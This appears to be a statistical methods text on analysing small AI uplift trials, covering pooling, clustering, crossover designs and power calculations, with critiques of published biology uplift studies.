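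A small example shows how partial pooling works. Suppose different people attempt each of four tasks, and the fourth task is the invented trial. For simplicity, the calculation works directly in percentage points, treats the estimates as normally distributed, and assumes that the true effects have a standard deviation τ of 10 points. The pooled estimate for a task is then

w · (its own difference) + (1 − w) · (the average effect), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

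| Task | People per arm | Observed difference | Standard error | Weight w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 9 | 0.55 | 14 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 9 | 0.55 | 17 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 9 | 0.55 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 50 | 19 | 0.21 | 26 |

The average effect, weighted toward the more precise tasks, is 19 points. Task D's estimate falls from 50 to 26 points because task D has only ten people per arm and the three larger tasks all show much smaller effects. Its 95% interval narrows from 12–88 points to about 5–46.

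### When pooling misleads

Pooling assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data the analyst had no reason to expect a larger effect on one than on another. Suppose task D is the only one that involves programming, and the AI raises success on it by 50 points. Then the pooled estimate of 26 points is far too low, and the pooled interval excludes the true value. If the team knew in advance that task D was different, it should have included that difference in the model or analysed the task separately.

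When there are only a few tasks, the prior on τ largely determines the result, because the variation between them gives little information about τ. In the example, the four observed differences vary only slightly more than they would by chance, so the data are compatible both with no real variation (τ = 0) and with a τ of 30 points. The pooled estimate for task D would be 17 points if τ were zero and 42 if it were 30.

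The average μ can be more reliable than the estimates for individual tasks. Hong and colleagues applied several Bayesian models to the five tasks of their laboratory trial. The pooled estimates were broadly consistent across the models, but the estimates for individual tasks differed.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) proposes hierarchical Bayesian models as a general framework for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points each. Its examples are of AI models answering questions, but an uplift trial has a similar structure, with participants in place of AI models.

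In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the answers gives 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging within each domain first would give much the same result, but they argue that the standard error would then be unreliable.

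Luettgau and colleagues give the spread between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. This puts 95% of the probability on spreads below 0.2, or about 5 percentage points for success rates near 50%. They call their priors mildly informative, yet the two domains differed by 37 points, and about 8,000 answers were enough to override the prior. With 20 answers per domain, a success rate near 50% and a spread equal to the prior's scale, the model would move each domain's estimate about 95% of the way to the average. Anyone adapting the code to a small uplift trial should choose their own prior for this spread.

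Another example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, in which each model attempted each task ten times. The models usually either passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten, and a standard binomial model fits such results badly. Luettgau and colleagues therefore use a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a beta distribution. Participants in an uplift trial could produce a similar pattern if each either knows how to do a certain kind of task or does not.

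The weakest part of the framework is its rule for comparing two results. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that performance differs if the two 95% credible intervals do not overlap, and that it is equivalent if one interval lies entirely within the other. They treat partial overlap as inconclusive. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), another Bayesian framework for evaluating language models, also declares a difference only when intervals do not overlap.

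In the invented trial with uniform priors, the interval is 39% to 89% for the AI arm and 6% to 52% for the control arm. These overlap, so the trial is inconclusive under the rule, although the interval for the difference excludes zero and the probability of uplift is 98.5%. The equivalence rule is riskier. Suppose 5 of 10 people succeed with AI and 40 of 100 without it. The control arm's interval, 31% to 50%, lies inside the AI arm's, 23% to 77%, so the arms count as equivalent, even though the interval for the difference runs from about −19 to 38 points. There is no need to compare separate intervals, because the difference can be calculated directly from the posterior draws.

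### Arguments for and against

The main argument for Bayesian methods is that they extend easily to complicated designs. An analyst can use the same posterior draws of both rates to compute intervals for the difference, the risk ratio or the odds ratio. Bowyer and colleagues argue for Bayesian methods when questions are clustered or measures are not simple averages, where they found few ready-made alternatives. *Don't Pass@k* extends the beta-binomial model from pass-or-fail results to graded ones.

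Bayesian methods can also use earlier evidence. Suppose 4 of 20 people succeeded in a pilot with the same task and control resources. Adding them to the invented trial's control arm, with uniform priors otherwise, raises the lower limit for the uplift from 4 to about 14 points. This treats the pilot's participants as though the team had randomly assigned them to the new control arm, so it can bias the estimate if they were less capable or had less time than the new participants.

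Hierarchical models do not have to be Bayesian. A tutorial from tidyverse, a collection of R packages, analyses repeated runs of an evaluation first with a frequentist mixed model, which needs no priors on the effects, and then with a Bayesian version. According to the tutorial, the Bayesian version takes more computation, and its convergence is less straightforward to check. Although *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a frequentist toolkit, it says that one of its own recommendations for intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods.

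Evidence from small agentic evaluations also favours hierarchical models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with simple intervals and two forms of bootstrap. As the amount of data varied, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times more stable than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. But stable estimates can still be inaccurate, because a strong prior keeps them stable even when the prior is wrong.

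Critics object that priors are arguable. Luettgau and colleagues reply that stating a prior opens an assumption to criticism, and that past results often make some values more plausible than others. They recommend using mildly informative priors and simulating data from them to check that the data are sensible. This is a good answer when data are plentiful, but with ten people per arm the prior can still determine whether the interval includes zero, so readers need to see the result under more than one prior.

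A second objection is that 95% credible intervals are guaranteed 95% coverage only on average over true rates drawn from the prior, not for every pair of true rates. This largely explains why Bayesian intervals did well in the main simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, which drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior. Coverage can be very poor when the prior conflicts with the true rates. For example, with ten people per arm and true rates of 90% and 10%, the sceptical prior's interval never contains the true uplift of 80 points, because its upper limit is below 80 even if all ten people succeed with AI and none succeed without it.

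Bowyer and colleagues tested this by drawing true rates from other distributions, including ones concentrated near 17% and 83%, while keeping the uniform prior. For a single success rate, the credible intervals became too wide, though the problem faded fairly quickly with more data. Across their experiments, Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the textbook interval. Because that is a weak standard in small panels, a team can also simulate its planned trial at several pairs of true rates and check the coverage of its chosen prior before recruiting anyone.

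The third objection is that analysts can make choices after seeing the data. A hierarchical analysis leaves more room for this than Newcombe's interval does, because the analyst must choose the priors, the random effects, the scale of the effects and which tasks to pool. Hong and colleagues selected their hierarchical model after the trial, using cross-validation, which favours models that predict held-out data well, and they labelled the analysis post hoc. Defenders can reply that frequentist analysts also choose among formulas, and that comparing models formally is better than picking one by its result.

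The documentation for UK AISI's *HiBayES* describes the software as a tool to use after exploring the data and candidate models. That approach suits evaluations of AI models because researchers can rerun them on fresh questions. A team running an uplift trial with twenty participants can rarely collect a second dataset, so it should write down the full model, including its priors, before the first participant starts.

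## When the same people answer many questions

Desk-based uplift trials often collect dozens of answers from each participant. Suppose the twenty people in the invented trial each answer 50 questions instead of attempting one task. The AI arm gets 30% right (150 of 500) and the control arm 20% (100 of 500). If all 1,000 answers were independent, the 95% interval for the uplift would be about 5 to 15 percentage points.

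One person's answers are not independent, because someone who searches well or remembers some biology tends to do better on all 50 questions. Ten people answering 50 questions each therefore provide much less information about people in general than 500 people answering one question each.

### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between two answers from the same person. It is 0 if one person's answers are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person gets everything right or everything wrong. For right-or-wrong answers, it equals the variance of people's success rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. If the average is 50% and people's rates have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, ρ is 0.16²/0.25, or about 0.1.

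A single answer has variance p(1 − p). If one person gives m answers, the variance of their total is the sum of m such variances plus a covariance of ρ · p(1 − p) for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of answers:

m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the amount by which correlation multiplies the variance. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 500 answers in one arm then give as much information about that arm's success rate as about 85 independent answers (500/5.9).

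The table shows how many independent answers the data from ten people are worth.

| Intraclass correlation | 10 answers each | 50 answers each | 200 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92 | 336 | 669 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 85 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 32 | 33 |

The effective number of answers from ten people can't exceed 10/ρ, which is 100 when ρ is 0.1, however many questions they answer. Doubling the number of questions per person from 50 to 100 would raise the effective number from 85 to 92, while doubling the number of people instead would raise it to 169.

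In the example, accounting for the correlation increases the standard error of the difference by a factor of √5.9, from 2.7 to 6.6 points, and the interval becomes −3 to 23 points. If the AI had no effect, a z-test that treated the answers as independent would find a significant difference in about 42% of trials instead of 5%.

### People and questions are both samples

The questions in a trial are usually selected from a larger set that researchers could have asked. A different 50 questions might have been easier or suited the AI better. Whether the interval should allow for this variation depends on what the team wants to claim.

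Suppose ten people answer the same 50 questions and get half of them right. Personal success rates have a standard deviation of 16 points as before, and the questions' success rates have one of 30 points. The standard error then depends on what would change if someone repeated the trial:

| What changes in a repeat | Standard error (points) | What the interval is about |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 5.3 | People in general, on these 50 questions |
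| Questions only | 4.5 | These ten people, on questions of this kind |
| Both | 6.8 | People in general, on questions of this kind |

Treating all 500 answers as independent gives 2.2 points, which is too small for any of these claims.

If both arms answer the same questions, differences in difficulty cancel out of the comparison, but differences in how much the AI helps on each question do not. If the uplift has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, a sample of 50 questions adds a separate error of 20/√50 = 2.8 points. Combining it with the 6.6 points from the people gives a standard error of 7.2. Most of that error comes from the people, but with only five questions, the error from the questions would be larger, at 8.9 points.

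A team that cares only about a fixed list of tasks, such as the steps of one protocol, can reasonably use an interval that ignores the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A claim about "biology tasks" in general needs an interval that accounts for the choice of both participants and questions.

### One score per participant

The simplest remedy is to reduce each person's answers to a single score, such as the percentage they got right, and compare the scores. The trial then has ten independent numbers in each arm, and an ordinary t-test and t interval apply. In the example, people's scores would typically have a standard deviation of about 16 points in the AI arm and 14 in the control arm. The standard error is again 6.6 points, but the multiplier is 2.10 instead of 1.96 because the spread is estimated from only twenty people. The interval is −4 to 24 points.

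This method requires no estimate of ρ, because the spread of the scores already reflects it. It works best when everyone answers the same questions. If some people get harder questions, their scores differ for reasons unrelated to ability or AI access, and people who answer only a few questions have noisier scores. The t interval also becomes unreliable when success is rare, because most scores are zero.

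### Cluster-robust standard errors

Cluster-robust standard errors keep the individual answers but allow any pattern of correlation among answers from the same person, who forms a "cluster". For one arm with N answers in total, the standard error is

SE = (1/N) · √( Σ (sᵢ − mᵢ · p̂)² )

where the sum runs over people, sᵢ is the number of questions that person i got right, mᵢ is the number they answered, and p̂ is the arm's success rate. In the AI arm, someone with 25 right answers out of 50 contributes (25 − 15)² = 100 to the sum. With independent answers, the average contribution would be about 10.

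When everyone answers the same number of questions, this standard error is nearly the same as the one calculated from participants' scores, but it divides by the number of people instead of one fewer. Analysts also often multiply it by 1.96 instead of a t value. Both choices make the interval too narrow when there are few people. With normally distributed scores, the nominal 95% interval covers the true difference about 92% of the time with ten people per arm and 82% with three, no matter how many questions each person answers. In balanced trials, dividing by one fewer and using a t value corrects this.

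Bowyer and colleagues tested cluster-robust intervals on simulated evaluations of AI models. Their clusters were groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text, but the same mathematics applies when each cluster is one person's answers. They drew an overall success rate uniformly between 0 and 1, drew each cluster's own rate from a beta distribution around it, and used those rates to simulate right and wrong answers. In small datasets, neither the ordinary interval nor the cluster-robust one had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian interval based on a clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size.

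The simulation was a severe test because its clusters usually differed a lot. A parameter d, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, controlled how much they differed, and the intraclass correlation in such a model is 1/(1 + d). The median correlation was therefore about 0.59, and only about one draw in 8,000 would give a correlation of 0.1 or less. With correlations near 0.6, many clusters are entirely right or entirely wrong, and normal approximations fail badly. The Bayesian priors also matched the distributions that had generated the data, as in the simulations described earlier. The simulation shows that clustering corrections can fail with few clusters, but they would probably fail less badly in a trial where people differ only moderately.

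When each cluster has many answers, an obvious frequentist option is to compute one score per cluster and then a t interval from those scores. This method also needs scores that are not heavily skewed.

### Mixed models and permutation tests

A mixed model can account for differences between people and between questions at the same time. It extends the hierarchical model described earlier by giving each question, as well as each participant, a random effect. Its interval can then apply to new people answering new questions, and participants don't all have to answer the same questions. But ten people provide little information about how much people in general differ. The estimated variance between them can even be zero by chance, in which case the model treats answers from the same person as independent.

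A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. The analyst computes the difference between the arms' average scores, then recomputes it for every way of dividing the same twenty people into two arms of ten. In practice, a random selection of several thousand divisions is enough. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The test is valid even with few people and oddly distributed scores, provided the researchers assigned people to the arms at random.

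In a permutation test, the analyst must keep each person's answers together when shuffling them between groups, because the researchers randomised people, not answers. Shuffling the 1,000 answers individually would bring back the false positives of the naive z-test. When each person has only one pass-or-fail result, the permutation test is Fisher's exact test.

### Crossover designs

In a crossover design, each person works both with and without the AI, on different but comparable tasks. Each person serves as their own control, so differences in general ability cancel out. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes this design for measuring uplift among experts, because their backgrounds vary so much that two small groups are hard to compare.

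Suppose ten people each attempt one task with AI and a matched task without it, and again 7 of 10 succeed with AI and 2 of 10 without. Calculating an interval requires not only these totals but also the paired table, which counts the people who succeeded both times (a), only with AI (b), only without it (c), and neither time (d).

McNemar's test uses only the people whose two results differ. If the AI makes no difference, each of them is equally likely to have succeeded with it or without it, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of one half. The approximate version of the test compares

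z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

with a normal distribution. At least six people must have differing results before the exact two-sided version can reach significance at the 5% level, since five out of five gives 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

For an interval, Newcombe adapted his square-and-add method to paired data in 1998. The lower limit becomes

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √( (p̂₁ − l₁)² − 2φ(p̂₁ − l₁)(u₂ − p̂₂) + (u₂ − p̂₂)² )

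and the upper limit changes in the same way. Here φ is the correlation between people's two results. Newcombe's preferred version reduces a positive φ to avoid making the interval too narrow in small samples. In the same year, Toshiro Tango published a paired score interval, which contains every difference Δ for which

(b − c − nΔ) / √( n(2q̃ + Δ(1 − Δ)) )

lies between −1.96 and 1.96. The number of people is n, and q̃ is the probability of succeeding only without AI that best fits the data if the true difference is Δ. At Δ = 0 the expression reduces to the approximate McNemar statistic, so Tango's interval and that test always agree.

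Three paired tables with the same totals show how much the pairing matters. The intervals are in percentage points.

| Both / only with AI / only without / neither | Exact McNemar p-value | Newcombe, paired | Tango |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 5 / 0 / 3 | 0.063 | 8 to 73 | 8 to 76 |
| 1 / 6 / 1 / 2 | 0.125 | 2 to 76 | −2 to 79 |
| 0 / 7 / 2 / 1 | 0.180 | −8 to 82 | −9 to 82 |

In the first row, everyone who succeeded without AI also succeeded with it, and ten people give about the same interval as twenty did in two separate arms (7 to 74 points by Newcombe's unpaired method). In the last row, nobody succeeded both with and without AI, and the crossover is less precise than the two-arm trial. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the two success rates.

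Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired comparisons, in which two AI models answered the same questions and their results were usually positively correlated. The non-Bayesian intervals they tested had coverage far below the target in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model of the pairs. They consider a Bayesian interval that ignores the pairing a reasonable fallback, though it may be wider than necessary.

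When each person answers many questions both with and without AI, the natural summary is their success rate with AI minus their rate without it. With ten people, this gives ten differences and a t interval with nine degrees of freedom. The design effect from the start of this section would overstate the uncertainty, because it includes differences in ability that cancel when each person is compared with themselves. The remaining variation is mainly in how much the AI helps different people. A mixed model for a crossover should therefore let the AI's effect vary from person to person, or its interval for the effect on people in general will be too narrow.

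### Carry-over

The main weakness of a crossover is carry-over, where one condition affects results in the next. Suppose the true success rates are 70% with AI and 20% without. Half the participants start with the AI and learn enough from its explanations to raise their later success rate without it to 40%. The average rate without AI is then 30%, and the trial measures an uplift of 40 points instead of 50. Carry-over can also inflate the estimate, for example if people used to the AI make less effort without it.

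Drug trials deal with carry-over by waiting for the first drug to leave the body, but people don't reliably forget what they have learned. Varying the order of the conditions balances out ordinary practice and fatigue, but not carry-over that is stronger in one order than the other. Analysing only each person's first task avoids carry-over, but it turns a ten-person crossover into a trial with five people per arm.

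### Ten people and hundreds of answers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* combines a crossover with a two-arm trial. Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Their main result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

The ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between AI and internet-only from one task to the next, so assignment was systematic, not random. Participants picked task labels from a shared spreadsheet, and the labels determined their starting condition. They worked on whichever question set had the fewest completed tasks.

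The written sets contained 206 questions, and all but 18 had two participants per question. The paper does not make clear whether that means two in total or two per condition, so the ten people gave either about 390 or about 790 answers.

The researchers randomly assigned the other 47 people to a condition and a coding or long-form task. Most did only one task, so the ordinary two-arm methods suit this part of the trial. On one coding task, breaking down gene fragments, the average score was 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without. If the task was pass or fail, these averages fit 7 of 9 people passing with AI and 1 of 6 without, which matches the 15 participants listed for the task. Newcombe's interval for the difference would then be 10 to 82 percentage points.

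The paper does not explain how the researchers computed the headline interval or which results they treated as independent. It calls the range an odds-ratio interval, which fits the adjusted accuracies it reports, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. Accuracy with AI was 12 points higher, or about 3.4 times as high, so "4.16 times as accurate" describes the odds, not the accuracy. Even a modest gain in points can look large as a ratio when the starting rate is this low. It is also unclear how the calculation handled tasks with partial credit, such as the long-form virology task, where scores averaged 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without.

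An appendix describes suitable models, but for analyzing how participants wrote about their work. These models had random effects for participants and questions and, where the software could fit it, an AI effect that varied by person. If the fit failed, the researchers used simpler methods, including cluster-robust standard errors. Nothing in the paper shows that they applied any of these methods to accuracy.

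The paper also reports some results as shares of participants that can't come from counting each person once. It states that 98.5% of 57 participants in the control condition did independent research, but the highest share below 100% that 57 or fewer people can give is 56 of 57, or 98.2%. The percentages fit 68 units in the control condition and 77 in the AI condition, so some people must have been counted more than once. The widely quoted finding that 89.6% of participants with AI reported no difficulty with safeguards fits 69 of those 77 units.

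Despite these gaps, there is strong evidence that the AI helped these ten people on these questions. The interval would include an odds ratio of 1 only if the standard error on the log-odds scale were about three times as large. Most of the data come from people who worked in both conditions, so differences in general ability can't easily explain the difference between conditions. The average effect would be in doubt only if the AI's benefit varied enormously among the ten people.

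The size of the effect for novices in general is much less certain. Participants did better with AI on seven of the eight task sets, but six of those seven results came from the same ten people, so those six are not independent. Most of the people who did the written tasks were hourly staff working in person, and may also have learned from one another. Participants alternated between conditions over two months, so the effects of one condition could easily have carried over into the other, and the paper's discussion of limitations does not mention this.

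### Criticism of the trial

Public criticism has mostly been about the headline and the realism of the tasks. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, objects that a multiplier of 4.16 makes a rise in accuracy from 5% to only 17% sound more impressive than it is. It also criticises the small sample and the participants' uneven backgrounds. The point about base rates is fair. Uneven backgrounds matter less for the written questions, because each person worked in both conditions, but ten people are still a small sample of novices.

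One question in the post is why the researchers did not test the same people on the same question, first without AI and then with it. This would remove differences between questions, but people would have had more time on the question by their second attempt, and the measured effect of AI would include any improvement from that extra time. Researchers could measure how much the extra time helps on its own by giving a comparison group two internet-only sessions.

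*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares this trial with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, repeats the headline claim that novices with AI were roughly four times as accurate as controls, without mentioning that the figure is an odds ratio. Neither post examines how the researchers computed the interval, and the researchers do not appear to have replied to the criticism.

Readers could answer much of the statistical question if the study reported each of the ten people's success rates with and without AI, twenty numbers in all. If all ten did better with AI, a permutation test that swapped the two conditions within each person would give a p-value of 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The spread of the ten differences would show how much the average might change with ten other people.

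## How panel size limits precision and power

A team usually has to recruit more participants to learn more about people in general. Precision improves slowly as a panel grows, and a trial may need hundreds of people in each arm when success is rare.

### Interval width and the square root

For two arms of n people each, half the width of the 95% interval is approximately

h = 1.96 · √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

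Because n is under the square root, halving the width takes four times as many people. The interval is widest when both true rates are 50%, where the formula reduces to h = 1.386/√n.

| People per arm | Approximate half-width (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 44 |
| 25 | 28 |
| 50 | 20 |
| 100 | 14 |
| 400 | 7 |

Increasing each arm from 10 to 25 people adds 30 participants and reduces the Wald half-width by 16 percentage points, while increasing each arm from 100 to 400 adds 600 participants and reduces it by 7. Wald half-widths are only a rough guide for the smallest panels.

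Enlarging just one arm can narrow the interval only so much. With ten people in the control arm and an unlimited number in the AI arm, the half-width would still be 31 percentage points.

### Sample size for a chosen power

Power is the probability that a trial yields a significant result if the true effect has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% or 90%.

A two-sided test at the 5% level finds uplift when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The observed difference varies around the true difference Δ, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. For 80% power, Δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing out the standard error and solving for n gives

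n = 2.80² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / Δ²

For a control rate of 5% and an AI rate of 20%, this is 7.85 × 0.2075/0.0225, or about 73 people per arm. The last column of the table includes a standard allowance for Fisher's exact test.

| Control rate | AI rate | People per arm, simple formula | People per arm, Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 73 | 88 |
| 10% | 20% | 196 | 219 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 | 474 |

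The simple formula overestimates power, partly because it uses the unpooled standard error, while the z-test uses the pooled one, which is slightly larger. Exact tests lose more power because, with whole-number counts, their actual false-positive rate is below 5%. With 73 people per arm, Fisher's test would have only about 70% power to detect a rise from 5% to 20%.

The shortfall is worse in small panels. With true rates of 70% and 20% and ten people per arm, the formula gives 74% power, but the exact power is 62% for Boschloo's test and 43% for Fisher's. If the control rate is 20%, Fisher's test with ten people per arm reaches 80% power only when the AI raises the success rate to about 88%.

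Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With ten per arm, Fisher's test can reject only if the observed difference is at least 50 points. Suppose the AI raises success from 20% to 40%. The test then finds uplift in about 6% of trials, and each of those trials overstates the 20-point effect by a factor of at least 2.5.

### Planning for width

A team can instead choose the half-width it wants and solve for n:

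n = 1.96² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / h²

Choosing a sample size for power can give a very different answer from choosing one for precision. With the rates assumed for the invented trial, 70% and 20%, the power formula gives 12 people per arm, but the interval would then extend about 34 points on either side of the estimate. A half-width of 10 points would require 143 people per arm.

When a trial has 80% power to detect a difference Δ, its interval has a half-width of about 0.7Δ. If the observed difference in the 73-per-arm trial equaled the planned 15 points, the interval would run from about 4 to 26 points. That would show that the AI helps, but not whether it helps a little or a lot. If the observed difference were half the planned one, the interval would include both zero and 15 points.

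Planning for power suits a team that only needs to know whether an effect of a certain size exists. It requires a guess at the effect, and teams may be tempted to guess a large one because that makes the trial cheaper. Planning for width requires guesses at the two rates instead, and a team with no idea of the rates can assume 50% for both. Planning for width suits most uplift trials better, because the people who use the results usually want to know how much the AI helps. The planned width is only an expectation, though, and some trials will produce wider intervals.

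### When success is rare

If the true rate is p, the probability that nobody in a group of n succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an exact one-sided 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 of 10, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 26%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit for 0 of n is close to 3/n unless n is small. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 30% for ten people, which is somewhat too high, and 3% for 100 people, where the exact limit is 2.95%.

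The upper confidence limit on the success rate with AI is also an upper limit on uplift, because uplift can't exceed that success rate. If all ten people in the AI arm fail, the trial rules out an uplift above 26 percentage points at one-sided 95% confidence, whatever happens in the control arm. Ruling out an uplift above 1 point in this way would take about 300 people in the AI arm, all of whom would have to fail.

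The same equation shows that an arm needs 149 people for a 95% chance of at least one success if the true success rate is 2%.

Outcomes vary less when success rates are near zero, so detecting a 15-point uplift takes about 73 people per arm if the rate rises from 5% to 20%, but 171 if it rises from 42.5% to 57.5%. When success is rare, however, the effects of interest are usually small in percentage points. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes 432 people per arm, and a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. Both trials would produce roughly 65 to 70 successes in total, so for a given ratio, power depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants.

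### How the wet-lab trial arrived at its size

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, success on the main outcome meant completing three tasks. The team estimated its assumed success rates from simulations of a pilot. The table lists these beside the rates later observed in the control arm.

| Task | Assumed, control | Assumed, AI | Observed, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% |
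| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% |

Multiplying the assumed success rates for the three tasks would give combined rates of 13% and 31% in the two arms. The team assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and at virus production, which raised the combined rates to 18.8% and 40.4%. Detecting this difference with 90% power, using a one-sided z-test at the 5% level, required about 75 people per arm. The team aimed to enrol 160 people to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

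A two-sided test would have needed about 92 participants per arm. Before learning who was in which arm, the team replaced the planned z-test with a one-sided Fisher's exact test because there were too few successes for a normal approximation. At the planned rates, Fisher's test would have needed about 84 participants per arm.

The larger problem was that the assumed success rates for cloning and virus production were wrong. Hong and colleagues write that the protocols proved much harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot testing had suggested. They also write that cell culture success was much higher than anticipated, but the 55% observed in the control arm is close to the 53% assumed in their sample-size calculation.

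Forecasters expected lower rates than the team did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The next table uses their median forecasts to recalculate the trial size, keeping the one-sided z-test.

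| Source of the rates | Control, AI | People per arm for 90% power | Power with 75 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial plan | 18.8%, 40.4% | 75 | 90% |
| All forecasters | 12%, 27% | 118 | 75% |
| Superforecasters | 8%, 16% | 281 | 44% |
| Virologists | 30%, 40% | 388 | 36% |

The virologists were the most optimistic about novices, but the effect they forecast would need the largest trial to detect, because it was small and the expected success rates were in a range where results vary a lot. The gap between two median forecasts may differ from the gap a typical forecaster expected. The forecasts could not have improved the trial's plan, because Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025, when the trial was already running.

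### Power calculated after the trial

After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the success rate observed in the control arm. They report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. With a control rate of 6.6%, those odds ratios correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17% in the AI arm.

Both figures look too high for the test the team used. Exact binomial calculations give the one-sided Fisher's test about 23% power for an odds ratio of 2 and just under 60% for an odds ratio of 3. The control rate is also uncertain, because it comes from 5 successes among 76 people, with a Wilson interval of 3% to 15%. If anything, the lower power strengthens the conclusion that the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds. At the observed control rate, a one-sided z-test would have needed about 440 people per arm to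 have 90% power for that effect.

This calculation is informative because it takes only the control rate from the data. The effect sizes are assumed odds ratios of 2 and 3, and readers can judge whether effects of that size would matter.

Power computed at the observed effect is much less useful. It is the probability that such a trial would give a significant result if the true difference equalled the observed one. For a z-test, this probability depends only on the p-value. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to observed power of about 50%, and a p-value of 0.20 to about 25%. Reporting low observed power alongside a non-significant p-value therefore adds no information. In the wet-lab trial, where slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without, observed power would be about 2%, which doesn't show whether the trial could have detected a useful amount of uplift.

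### What a larger trial would cost

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to one of its researchers in a post published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At that rate, a trial with 440 people per arm would cost about $11 million, but the actual figure would probably be a good deal lower because most of the original trial's cost was fixed.

The post argues that money is a smaller barrier than staff, since the trial took four people's full attention for over a year. The trial's cost was also within the range for biology benchmarks, and the post puts two leading ones at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. But laboratory space and supervision would also have to grow with the panel, and a team that can raise $2 million can't necessarily raise five times as much.

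According to the same post, giving recruited participants another AI model is straightforward. That is true if everyone in the AI arm may use every model, as in this trial. If each model has its own arm, each comparison with the control arm becomes less precise. Dividing 153 people among three arms instead of two would widen each interval by about 22%.

The post gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. That is close to the rise from 5% to 20% worked out above, so a repeat of the same size would be just about large enough to detect it, but too small to detect smaller gains. After learning the results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction of 11% success with AI for a repeat in 2030. If the control rate stayed at 6.6%, a two-sided test would need about 650 people per arm to detect that difference with 80%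 power.

### Graded and stepwise outcomes

Recording only whether people pass a test discards information in their scores. If scores are normally distributed and the AI shifts everyone's score up slightly, counting how many people reach a pass mark that half of them reach uses about 64% of that information. If only 5% reach the mark, the count uses about 22%, so a trial would need about 335 people per arm to get as much information as full scores from 75 per arm.

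In complex laboratory tasks, researchers can record how far each person got as well as whether they finished. Hong and colleagues divided molecular cloning into seven steps, from starting the task to producing two correct DNA constructs, and did the same for three other tasks. They then used ordinal regression to estimate whether people in the AI arm tended to reach later steps, which gave stronger signs of a benefit than counting the people who finished. Active Site explains that differences in these intermediate outcomes were easier to detect because success rates were nearer 50%, but that the outcomes are less direct proxies for completing the whole sequence.

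The main drawback of measuring progress by steps is that it is indirect, since an AI system might help people start a task without helping them finish it. Researchers also have to define the steps before anyone sees the data, and the steps are not independent, because nobody reaches step five without passing step four. The AI arm did better on 16 of 17 steps in Active Site's summary and on 21 of 22 in the paper. The count depends on how finely one divides the task, and dividing it more finely does not add evidence.

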